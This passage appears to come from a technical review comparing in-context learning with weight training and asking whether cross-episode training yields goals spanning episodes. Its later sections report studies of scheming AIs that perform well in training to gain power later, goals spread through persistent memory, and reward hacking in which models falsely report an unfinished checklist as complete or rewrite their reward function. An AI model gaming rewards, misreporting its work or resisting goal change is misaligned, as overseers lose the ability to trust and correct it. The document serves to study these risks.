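Shinn and colleagues compared Reflexion with memory-free retry on ALFWorld and found a gap of about 22 percentage points after 12 attempts. Bai and colleagues found a gap of 1.5 points after six attempts with a different model. Their result shows that the large gap is not a general property of the method, but it does not refute the original result, because the model and the number of attempts differed.

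The HotPotQA results differ mainly in the control, the agent without reflections. Reflexion improved by a similar amount in both studies, from 39% to 51% in the original and from 36% to 49% in the new one. In the original, the control never answered a question correctly after failing it once. In the new study, it later answered 14 of 64 failed questions correctly, one more than the agent with reflections. Reflexion's improvement is therefore evidence for reflections only in the original study.

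The gains reported for Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and ACE were measured on series of different tasks against an agent without memory. VRL-Bench cannot test these claims because it wipes the memory between cases. Continual-ARC lends some support to the most dramatic claim, GPT-4o's gain in the Game of 24. That gain came from a stored Python program, and stored programs also saved the most in Lenton and colleagues' experiments.

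ReasoningBank gained about 8 points on WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this gain is harder to attribute to its lessons because Zhao and colleagues found, using the same model and benchmark, that nonsense worked about as well as real lessons. ACE provides better evidence that content matters, at least for labelling items in company reports, where it performed worse with deliberately harmful lessons than with no playbook.

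## How learning in context differs from changing weights

A developer who finds a useful lesson can leave it in the agent's memory or train the model on it. The table compares the two options.

| | Learning in context | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the change | Text placed before the model | The network's learned numbers |
| How credit reaches an action | The model or the software around it has to work out what mattered | The training algorithm calculates it from rewards |
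| Storage limit | The context window | A fixed number of bits, shared with everything the model already knows |
| Speed | One episode can be enough | Usually many examples or episodes |
| Generalization | Often better at using a fact in a new way | Often better at absorbing a pattern from many examples |
| Forgetting | Text has no effect once it leaves the context | New training can damage old abilities |
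| Who is affected | Every agent that reads the text | Every copy that runs the new weights |
| Cost | The model processes the text at each use | Mostly a single payment, for training |
| Reading and undoing | People can read and delete single entries | People can restore an old copy, but can't easily remove one lesson |

A note in one user's memory normally affects only that user, while new weights behind a commercial product affect all its users. But a company can also give all its agents the same skill folder, or train a small set of added weights for a single customer.

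### Learning algorithms inside a frozen transformer

A policy gradient method uses a fixed calculation to assign credit to actions. Nobody programs such a calculation into a frozen transformer, but it might have learned one during training.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a single attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent. Their task is linear regression. The context contains *N* pairs of an input *x*ᵢ and a target *y*ᵢ, and the model has to predict the target for a new input *x*. A linear model predicts *Wx*. If *W* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the prediction to

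$$Wx = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x)$$

An attention layer can compute the same sum by weighting each old target by how well its input matches the new one, then adding the results. Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and η is 0.4. Gradient descent moves *W* from 0 to 2, so the prediction for *x* = 3 is 6. The attention layer adds 1.2 from the first pair and 4.8 from the second, which also gives 6, without ever computing *W*.

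The proof uses weights chosen by hand and *linear attention*, which omits the softmax step that normally turns attention scores into proportions. But when von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on random regression tasks, its predictions almost exactly matched those of gradient descent. They call a network like this a mesa-optimizer because it has learned through training to run an optimization of its own. Here it optimizes only the fit of a linear model, and von Oswald and colleagues expect their result to explain a limited part of in-context learning.

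Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a similar result for *temporal-difference learning*. This method estimates the value of a state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on. After a move from state *s* to state *s*′ with reward *r*, it updates the estimate *v*:

$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\, v(s') - v(s)\big]$$

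Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount. Suppose the sneaker buyer values a results page at 0.5 and moves to a product page it values at 0.8, with no reward yet. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, its estimate for the results page rises to 0.65, so an early step can receive credit before the purchase is made.

Wang and colleagues prove that each layer of a transformer with linear attention can carry out one round of such updates on the whole context. In a test on 300 random tasks, a 15-layer transformer's value estimates improved as its context grew, with its weights fixed. Training a transformer to estimate values on many tasks also produced weights of the kind in the proof, but the theory only partly explains why. For a single layer, they prove that these weights belong to a set that training does not leave after reaching it, but they do not prove that training reaches that set.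 The results cover estimating the value of a given policy, but an agent must also choose its actions.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi found that ordinary language models fit these constructions poorly (*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, 2023). The order of examples does not affect gradient descent on a whole batch, but it did affect LLaMa-7B's answers. Examples in the context also changed the model's output probabilities differently from training on them. The construction for linear regression requires some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the model's matrices had far fewer values near zero. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

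A network can also improve in context without running a general learning algorithm. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* notes that early systems may have matched a new task to a similar training task and acted as if the two were the same. This would explain why they generalized poorly to unfamiliar tasks.

### How scores affect the next answer

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied the case closest to reinforcement learning, in which the context contains a model's earlier answers with their scores. They show that linear attention can change the model's internal state *h* to

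$$h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i$$

where *y*ᵢ is a vector that represents answer *i* and *r*ᵢ is its score. If the scores are measured from their average, the sum moves the model towards its best answer and away from its worst, as REINFORCE does through the weights. The match is exact only in a simplified model with one layer and a trivial output step.

Five open models behaved roughly as this predicts. Kaneko and Baldwin gave each model eight scored answers in context and measured how much this changed each answer's probability. On reading and arithmetic tasks, the rank correlation between an answer's score and the change in its probability was between 0.49 and 0.74. When they instead trained the models with one REINFORCE step on the same eight answers, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity above 0.45 with the changes from context, on a scale where 0 means unrelated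 and 1 means the same direction. The two methods therefore changed the models in related but clearly different directions.

Shuffling the scores among the answers removed the correlation. Kaneko and Baldwin take this as evidence that the models respond to the numbers themselves. That follows only if Kaneko and Baldwin compared the changes with the true scores, because a model that follows the numbers would still track the shuffled ones. Erasing the model's internal representation of the scores provides more direct evidence, since it weakened the correlation, most strongly in the later layers.

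These results can be reconciled with Kwon and colleagues' finding that reversed rewards barely reduced a model's gain from its earlier attempts. Kaneko and Baldwin measured the probability of answers already in the context, while Kwon and colleagues measured the success of new ones, and a model can favour its best old program without learning how to write a better one.

### Context as a temporary weight change

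In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a small network that begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix *W*. Let *a* be the attention output without some piece of context and *a*_C the output with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that removing the context and adding

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

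to the weights leaves the result unchanged. Multiplying the new matrix by *a* confirms this, since (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa*_C. Of all the changes that achieve this match, Δ*W* is the smallest.

The result requires only that *a* is not zero. It holds for any context, even in a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues also describe the effect of successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is largely algebra, because any series of changes can be written that way with a suitable choice of loss. In experiments on linear regression, however, the implied weight changes closely resembled those from actual training.

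The weight change that reproduces the effect of a context depends on the token the model is processing, so in general no single change reproduces it exactly for every input. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof that context is equivalent to a weight change to the designs of current models and tested it on Gemma 3. They prompted the model to give a Mars weather forecast as a slightly annoyed robot. With patched weights and no prompt, it gave almost the same probabilities for each next token. However, the program had to compute new patches for every token from the full context, so the model did not acquire a lasting trait.

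### Capacity and the amount of data

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure both kinds of learning by how many bits they save when the model predicts new data. On average, the saving is

$$\text{gain} = \text{information stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

*Prior repair* means correcting wrong default expectations, for example about the format of an answer. A text can do this without containing any information about the question, which might partly explain why nonsense worked about as well as ReasoningBank's lessons. *Decoding loss* is the shortfall when a model doesn't make the best use of what it has stored, for example when it reads a lesson but ignores it.

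The window limits how much the context can store, and the size of the network limits the weights. If a model has *P* weights of *b* bits each, then

$$I(\theta;\, \text{new data}) + I(\theta;\, \text{old data}) \le bP$$

where *I* is the number of bits the weights contain about each set of data. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, adds no space. A model with 4 billion weights of 16 bits has room for at most 64 billion bits, so one lesson need not displace anything, but a large amount of new material might. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which fine-tuned models partly forgot general language abilities that models with many examples in context retained.

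Chlon and Huang compared learning in context with fine-tuning on a small transformer trained to do regression in context. When all the examples fit in the model's 16-example window, learning in context did better, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made predictions worse. The benefit of context stopped growing once the window was full. Fine-tuning overtook it at 256 examples and reached 10.7 bits at 1,024, close to the maximum of 11.5 for any method. In a test that used two different models to predict air pressure on wing sections, the in-context learner likewise did better with few designs, but the model trained from scratch did better with 128.

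The regression model was built to learn in context, which gives context an advantage when data are scarce. A general language model may use its context less well. Chlon and Huang fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on Shakespeare passages short enough to fit in its context window. The fine-tuned model predicted further passages better than GPT-2 did with the same training passages in its prompt, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. GPT-2's predictions must therefore have been at least that much worse than the best possible predictions from its prompt.

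### Which generalizes further

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning. In one test, every statement about a celebrity put the name before the description, and the model later had to choose the name that fitted a description. It was almost always right when the statements were in its context and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

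Earlier researchers named this failure the *reversal curse*. It is this large here partly because of the test's design. The model chose among four names, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored below that because the wrong options included names it had learned to produce after descriptions of other celebrities.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether models could pick up a pattern. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings of symbols from an artificial grammar, then checked whether the models assigned higher probabilities to new correct strings than to incorrect ones. Results from learning in context varied a lot with the model and the symbols used, while fine-tuning worked well throughout.

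| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find a celebrity's name from a description | Context far better |
| Reverse a comparison between nonsense words | Context better, by less |
| Draw a conclusion from two statements | Context much better |
| Answer reworded questions about learned facts | Context somewhat better |
| Draw conclusions about a category from a single fact | Little difference, both weak |
| Recognize new strings from the same grammar | Fine-tuning better |
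| Recognize strings from a different grammar | No difference |

In the last case, both methods worked only if the new grammar was close to the old one. On MNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalized better to unfamiliar data. This agrees with *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023), which pointed out that earlier comparisons favouring context had used models of different sizes. However, the models may have seen MNLI in their original training, which could distort the comparison.

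Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that learning in context works better than changing weights on some tasks because training mostly teaches a model what the training task requires, and does not prepare it for other uses of the same information. By contrast, in experiments that began in 1929, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored its food and water, but went straight to the food or water when they later needed it.

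Suppose the sneaker buyer passes a desk lamp on the way to the right shoes. A policy gradient strengthens the actions that led to the shoes, but the reward does not depend on the lamp. If a later task asks for a lamp, the old transcript still shows where it was. In experiments, models that retrieved the right past episode solved many problems that models relying on training alone did not. Retrieval in these experiments always found the right episode, whereas the harnesses in Continual-ARC often failed to find it.

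Long contexts also reduce accuracy. Gemini performed worse when given too many documents at once, so the researchers put only an eighth of their largest datasets in the context.

### Moving lessons into the weights

*Context distillation* trains a model without a text to give the answers it would give with the text. Chlon and Huang prove a lower limit on how much the new weights have to store:

$$\text{total mismatch in answers} \ge \text{bits the text contributes to the answers} - \text{bits stored}$$

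A note that names the correct door in the four-door room contributes 2 bits of information. Weights that store only 1 bit about the note, such as whether the prize is on the left or the right, must contribute at least 1 bit less than the note on average.

Dherin and colleagues tried a direct form of distillation. For each of up to 100 inputs, they computed the weight change that matched the effect of a context, then fitted one fixed change to all of them. The more inputs they used, the better this fixed change worked on new inputs. They tested this with a one-layer transformer on linear regression, which is a far simpler case than distilling an agent's playbook.

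Lampinen and colleagues had a language model reason over the documents in its context and write out rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to its training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset nearly matched in-context learning on the celebrity test and beat it on several others. The method takes more computation and requires someone to guess in advance which conclusions will matter. Algorithm distillation instead trains the process of improvement into the weights, though its source learner still reached a slightly higher final score than the distilled model.

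Training can also teach a model to use notes that stay outside the weights. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes the company's experiment on three collections of documents, including the files of an invented law firm. Claude models wrote notes about each collection. Smaller open models then trained with GRPO on questions about the documents, while the notes stayed fixed. In one illustration, an agent learns from a note that an old set-up guide has been replaced, then opens the current guide to check the details.

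According to Engram, training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same model with the same notes and an optimized prompt. Training cost 5 to 30% as much as building the notes. The training and test questions differed but concerned the same documents, so part of the gain could come from facts stored in the weights during training. Engram also reports that a model trained once still beat the untrained model after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, which supports its claim that the model mainly learned how to use notes. If so, the weights can hold habits that stay useful for a long time while facts that change are kept in the notes.

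### Do frozen weights keep a system's dispositions fixed?

An agent's dispositions, meaning how it tends to act across situations, can change even if nobody changes its model's weights. With an empty context, the model's policy π_θ(*a* | *x*, ∅) is the same before and after any number of episodes. But an agent that always loads its memory follows π_θ(*a* | *x*, *C*), and frozen weights place no general limit on how far the context *C* can move that policy. Goldwaser and colleagues' result means that, for any single token, a context can do what some change to the weights would do.

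Unlike training, which can build new abilities, stored text can only draw on those the model already has. Its effect on performance varies in practice. A stored program greatly improved GPT-4o's results in the Game of 24, while Training-Free GRPO's lessons improved results in mathematics far less than weight training did. Testing a model without its memory is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will behave with a full one.

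Deleting the text restores the earlier behaviour if nothing else has preserved its influence. Chlon and Huang point out that the model's stored computations can preserve it. Software usually keeps the results of processing earlier tokens to save work, and the results for every token after a deleted passage reflect that passage, so the program has to recompute them from the remaining text.

The same problem arises in a memory store. If a false note about door 2 led the agent to write a second note, deleting the first leaves the second in place. Deletion also fails if a developer has already trained the model on transcripts the note influenced. The reliable remedy then is to restore an older copy of the weights, which also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

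## Whether training across episodes gives a policy goals that span them

An agent that inspects the four-door room before opening a door gives up a possible prize now for better chances later. It may do this because its goals extend to later episodes, because it is following an instruction, or because it is copying another learner. Working out which later results could have affected the agent during training can help narrow down these explanations.

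### A game against one's past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can raise their scores by changing the situations they will face later. For example, the designers of a news recommender want it to predict clicks more accurately by getting better at prediction, but it can also raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict.

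An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. A change to the learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

To test this, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Each step of the game plays the part of an episode, and these are the rewards:

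| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the reward at the current step and subtracts 1 from the reward at the next. Always defecting therefore averages −1/2 per step, while always cooperating averages 0. The learner is supposed to maximize only the current step's reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

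The basic learner used REINFORCE and ignored all future rewards. It learned to defect, and a short calculation shows why. Let *p* be its probability of cooperating, and let *B* be 1 if it cooperated last time and 0 otherwise. The expected update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(B - \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{a=\text{cooperate}\} - \tfrac12\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\Big] = -\tfrac12\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

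*B* drops out because it is the same whichever action the agent takes now. On average, every update makes cooperation less likely, no matter how much the agent has gained from its past cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop. Many learners play in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. At regular intervals, the program ranks the learners only by their reward on the last step of the interval, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes the learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often learned to cooperate, although the reward and the inner learning algorithm had not changed.

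### Why selection can favour cooperation

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that the outer loop works over a longer period. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over several steps. With this loop, agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, so there must be another mechanism. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is collecting the bonus. A program that compares whole policies can therefore favour cooperators even if no score includes a future reward.

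In Krueger and colleagues' worked example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 1/2, and is copied over another agent. At the next step the new defector earns 1/2, but the original one earns −1/2 because it is now playing against its own previous defection. Under these payoffs, both defectors earn −1/2 at the following step while the cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts to replace defectors with cooperators, although Krueger and colleagues write that the cycle repeats.

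The second mechanism can work without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually chooses the action with the higher average. A version that ignored future rewards cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, and mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs in a larger set. This happened only when the agent was given an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

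In the cooperative runs, the average rewards for both actions stayed near −0.07. An agent that cooperates a share *c* of the time receives an average reward of (*c* − 1)/2 per step, so −0.07 implies cooperating 86% of the time, which fits the observed range. A single defection after cooperating gives a reward of 1/2, which raises the average for defecting. Each further defection gives −1/2 and lowers it again, so the two averages stay close together.

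Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the game at every step, so the bonus from cooperating goes to a rival learner. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic learner in most settings, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time in populations of ten with selection after every step. None of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time.

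The remedy failed in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and they become more loyal to the service when it shows them what they like. Recommenders that population-based training selected for accuracy became accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those from population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it.

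Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable here because the user populations drift apart, and a recommendation that suits one population may not suit another. Agents with memory could face the same problem, since an agent moved to another agent's memory store would find notes about different tasks.

### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

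Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether an advanced AI might perform well in training as a way to gain power later. An AI that does this must care about something beyond the episode, so the answer depends on what counts as an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes the *intuitive episode*, a natural-seeming unit with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess, from the *incentivized episode*, the stretch of time whose consequences training directly pressures the model to care about. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode is at most six months long, but it can be much shorter.

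The intuitive episode and the incentivized episode can differ in length. We might call a language model's prediction of a single token an episode, but its computations for that token also feed into its predictions of later ones. Training adjusts the computations partly for that effect, so the incentivized episode is longer than one token. In Krueger and colleagues' game, each step is an intuitive episode. It is also the incentivized episode for the basic learner, but an outer loop that adds up rewards over several steps makes the incentivized episode longer.

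In a footnote, Carlsmith wonders whether a policy gradient could still favour cooperation, because an agent that benefits from past cooperation earns more than it expected, which reinforces its current behaviour. The calculation above shows that this extra reward does not favour cooperation on average in Krueger and colleagues' game. It reinforces whichever action the agent takes, and these effects cancel on average.

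Carlsmith thinks outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradients. In one example, a thousand agents play a hundred games of StarCraft each, and developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. This creates some pressure to sacrifice earlier games for the last one. But a single choice among a thousand agents conveys at most about 10 bits of information, whereas the gradient updates continue throughout the games. An outer loop can exert more pressure if it selects often. In Krueger and colleagues' game, selection overcame a gradient that favored the opposite behavior.

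A comment on the LessWrong version of this part of Carlsmith's report argues that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. We can know by definition which stretch of time produces the training signal, but not which goals that signal will encourage. If developers reward a model for showing signs that it cares about the distant future, the reward arrives within the episode, but training pushes the model towards a goal beyond it. The commenter prefers the term "incentivizing episode".

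Carlsmith did not reply to the comment, but his text discusses a similar case, in which a company immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. He accepts that it may be natural to say this training directly pressures the model towards a long-term goal. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because the gradients do not depend on profits that arrive later.

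We can tell from the length of the incentivized episode which actual consequences can feed back into the weights, and "incentivized episode" is used here in that sense. The commenter is right that the length doesn't show what a model will care about.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one. A single transcript can therefore contain several episodes, for instance if a model does some work and then gets a separate reward for confessing its mistakes. By this definition, a LaMer trial contains episodes of different lengths, since an action gets credit for all remaining attempts and a reflection gets credit only for the next attempt.

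### How longer goals could arise

Carlsmith describes two ways in which a model could come to have goals beyond the incentivized episode.

In the first, such a goal arises independently of the model's understanding of its training. Goals do not have time limits by default. A model that gets five minutes for each mathematics problem may develop the goal of getting the problem solved, even after the five minutes are over. Training penalises this goal only if it lowers reward, as it would if the model spent its time writing a letter urging others to solve the problem within the next century.

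Developers can create such conflicts on purpose, for example by offering a model fewer gold coins now in return for more later and penalising it for accepting. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it does, a model that wants as many coins as possible over all time might refuse the trade to keep training from changing its goal.

In the second case, training produces a longer-term goal because such a goal improves performance. A model that understands its situation and has a long-term goal may seek reward so that training doesn't change that goal. If a model would earn more reward this way than by pursuing its present goal, gradient descent might extend the present goal's time horizon. This would require a series of small changes to the weights, each of which increases reward. Carlsmith doubts that such a series always exists but does not rule it out.

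*Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, an essay from 2026, considers models that want reward for its own sake. If training episodes are isolated, a model that wants reward in every episode behaves like one that wants it only in the current episode, so training may not remove the wider goal. If episodes can affect each other, the wider goal puts a model at a disadvantage, because leaving clues for later episodes uses up actions and a monitor may penalise it.

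The essay tentatively estimates a 55% chance that a reward-seeking model in the near future would care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that it would care about other episodes and hide this to protect its goal, and a 20% chance that it would care about them but not protect its goal. These are personal estimates, and the essay's direct evidence for goals that span episodes is weak. It cites a model built to cheat that, when asked to write a prompt for detecting cheaters, reasoned about how to weaken the prompt, even though nobody would use the detector on that episode.

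A memory store is one way for episodes to affect each other. If each episode is scored only on its own result, training will tend to reduce the time a policy spends on notes for later episodes, because that time is taken from the current one. The same notes can raise the score if it covers the whole trial.

### Five kinds of agent

We can compare systems by whether they favour inspecting the four-door room in the first of three episodes. As before, inspecting the room reveals where the prize is but uses up the episode.

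| System | What determines the change | Does it favour inspecting first? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with reflections | The text in its context | Only if the text leads it to |
| Prompt chosen by single-episode scores | Prizes in one episode | No, 0 against 0.25 |
| Prompt chosen by later-episode scores | Prizes in the third episode | Yes, 1 against 0.75 |
| Policy trained on the return of a trial | Discounted prizes in all three episodes | Yes, if *g* is above 0.41 |
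| Model that imitates a learner | The learner's recorded actions | Only if the learner inspected |

A reflection loop cannot give a frozen model new goals through its weights, but the model can still act for the sake of a later attempt. When prompted to write advice for the next attempt, it can do so as it would follow any other instruction. If the context says that two more attempts will follow, the model may also decide to inspect its environment.

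Text can also carry a goal from one episode to the next. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that a deployed agent with an ambitious long-term goal might spread it to other agents through persistent memory, and that the goal might need to arise only once. This is a prediction about future systems, but a milder form of persistence has already occurred in Reflexion, where an agent kept copying a mistaken reflection from one attempt to the next.

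GEPA, which selects prompts by their scores on separate attempts, would reject a prompt that tells the agent to inspect, provided that everything is reset between attempts. Krueger and colleagues' game shows what could happen if a carelessly built prompt optimizer lets something the agent has changed, such as a memory file, persist from one attempt to the next. The table gives the average reward per step, after the first step, for two prompts.

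| Prompt | Each prompt has its own game | The prompts take turns in one game |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −1 |
| Always defect | −1/2 | 1/2 |

The optimizer selects the cooperating prompt when each prompt has its own game, even though every score covers a single step. This happens because each attempt benefits from what the same prompt did last time, which is Krueger and colleagues' second mechanism. When the prompts take turns in a shared game, the defecting prompt benefits from the other's cooperation, as in context swapping. An optimizer meant to select for the current episode alone should therefore clear the memory before every scored attempt.

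If the optimizer chooses a prompt by its score on the third episode alone, a prompt to inspect first gets the highest score. So does a prompt to collect as many prizes as possible over the trial, provided the model works out that it should inspect. The first prompt describes a habit and the second a goal, and the difference would show in a trial of one episode, where an agent given the first prompt would inspect and earn nothing, while an agent given the second would open a door. In both cases, the optimizer changes only the prompt.

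**A policy trained on the return of a trial.** Here the pressure acts on the weights. With Jiang and colleagues' method of assigning credit, an action *a* in the first of three episodes contributes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,\big(G_1 + g\,G_2 + g^2\,G_3\big)\Big]$$

to the gradient, where *G*₁ is the return from that action to the end of the first episode, and *G*₂ and *G*₃ are the returns of the later episodes. If the cross-episode discount *g* is 0, the later returns vanish from this term. If *g* is above 0, they can make the action more or less likely.

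A positive discount is therefore necessary for this kind of pressure but not always sufficient. Even for an agent that can already use what it finds, inspecting is the better choice only when the discount is above 0.41.

The agent can still learn to use its history when *g* is 0, because actions in the second episode get credit for that episode's reward. But actions in the first episode get no credit for producing the information used in the second. Researchers can also select for performance across episodes in an outer loop, for example by training several models with *g* = 0 and keeping the one that solves the most tasks within three attempts. Carlsmith mentions selection by researchers as a possible source of long-term goals but considers it weak enough to ignore.

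Credit stops at the end of the trial, so inspecting in the last episode earns no reward at any value of *g*, and a policy that has learned its training task perfectly opens a door instead. The method rewards the policy for preparing for later episodes of the same trial, but not for preparing for the next trial.

The policy could still learn a goal that extends beyond a single trial. "Find the prizes in this trial" and "find as many prizes as possible" lead to the same behaviour in training if nothing the agent does can affect another trial. They could lead to different behaviour in use if the agent can leave a file that survives the trial. An agent with the wider goal might then spend the last episode of a trial preparing for the next one.

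Many deployed agents never have their memory wiped, so it may be unclear to them where a trial ends. Redwood Research argues that the episode length a model assumes matters for safety, because a model that seeks reward only in the current episode has little chance to take control if it assumes the episode is short. If it treats its entire deployment as one episode, taking control becomes a more plausible way to get reward.

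Algorithm distillation trains a model to predict a learner's actions in fixed records. The model's predictions cannot change those records, so training gives it no incentive to influence what it will see later. If the recorded learner inspected, the model learns to inspect too. The recorded learner could be Lin and colleagues' model, which was trained on the number of successes in a trial. The imitator would then copy behaviour that cross-episode credit had produced, without receiving such credit itself.

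### Behaviour that helps later episodes and the goal of helping them

An agent that inspects first may want prizes in later episodes, or it may have learned the rule "inspect every new room". Training on three-episode trials rewards both equally, so we need a situation in which they lead to different actions. Three changes to the four-door room would help:

| Change | Habit of inspecting | Wants prizes for itself in later episodes | Wants any agent to find prizes |
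|---|---|---|---|
| Only one episode remains | Inspects | Opens a door | Opens a door |
| The agent's memory will be wiped after each episode | Inspects | Opens a door | Opens a door |
| Only another agent will get the information and use it | Inspects | Opens a door | Inspects |

The predictions assume that the agent understands the change and believes it, and that the other agent can win more with the information than the first agent gives up. An agent with a more complicated habit, such as "inspect if more than one episode remains", would pass the first test without having any goal.

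Carlsmith raises the further difficulty that a model may measure time in tokens or steps instead of days. A model that has learned to finish within a certain number of steps could have a time-limited goal, but the limit might cover a very different period in use than in training.

Existing experiments with trial-based training do not show whether it gives a policy goals that span episodes. AdA's good results in one-episode trials suggest that it had not learned a habit of exploring no matter how many episodes remained. Jiang and colleagues always allowed LaMer up to three attempts, so its lower first-attempt success on MineSweeper and WebShop could reflect either such a habit or a goal that spans attempts.

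Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues test motives more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They train a model on invented documents about what graders and other authorities prefer, then observe whose preferences it follows. They find that training a model to exploit faulty rewards can make it more responsive to what graders want.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to that work, explains that the results fit both a model whose only aim is to please the grader and a model that pleases the grader now to achieve something later. To tell them apart, it proposes changing what the model believes about the grader's power over the model's long-term goals. A model that only aims to please the grader should behave the same whether or not it believes the grader has that power.

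## Reward hacking and errors carried between attempts

*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means getting a high reward through a flaw in how the reward is calculated, without doing what the designer intended. An improvement loop can preserve reward hacking even if no agent in it optimizes for later episodes. If the loop stores whatever scored well, it will store these attempts along with the legitimate successes, because both score well.

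### How a rare trick gets into the store

Suppose a coding agent passes a task's tests honestly on a share *h* of its attempts and by a trick on a share *q*, for instance by returning the exact value that a test expects. If it retries until it passes, the probability that its first pass is a trick is

$$\frac{q}{h+q}$$

With *h* at 30% and *q* at 1%, this is about 3%. On a harder task where *h* is 1%, it is 50%. At 3% per task, the agent has a 48% chance of having stored at least one trick after 20 tasks. From then on, it reads the trick as an example of success, which can raise *q* on every task with the same flaw.

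Testing single attempts with an empty memory measures only the original *q*. A hundred such attempts have a 37% chance of missing a trick that the agent uses 1% of the time. They also don't measure how often the agent would use the trick after seeing it succeed.

### From honest failure to gaming

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested for reward hacking on five tasks that reward cheating. In the mildest task, the model earns reward by agreeing with a user's philosophical views. In the most serious, it can rewrite the function that calculates its reward.

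In one of the intermediate tasks, a user asks whether everything on a checklist was done before an expensive experiment began. Some items assigned to the model are unfinished, and it is too late to do them. The model gets a reward of 1 for reporting that the checklist is complete and −1 otherwise. After a low reward, it is shown its score, reflects on how to do better and tries again with its earlier attempts in context.

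GPT-4o mini gamed this task in 2% of 512 trials but never in 10,240 single attempts. Extra attempts alone can't explain the difference. With no gaming in 10,240 attempts, the true rate per attempt is very probably below 0.03%, so a model making ten independent attempts per trial would game the task in less than 0.3% of trials. Stronger models gamed it far more often. GPT-4o did so in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%, while the rates with reflection reached 97%. Reflection alone never led a model to rewrite its reward function.

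McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its high-reward episodes, one task after another, and tested it without reflection. In two of three runs trained on episodes from trials with reflection, the model rewrote its reward function in a few test attempts, but it never did so after training on episodes from single attempts. The comparison is uneven because two of the three single-attempt runs stopped early for lack of successful episodes. Still, training can move a strategy that a model found through reflection into its weights.

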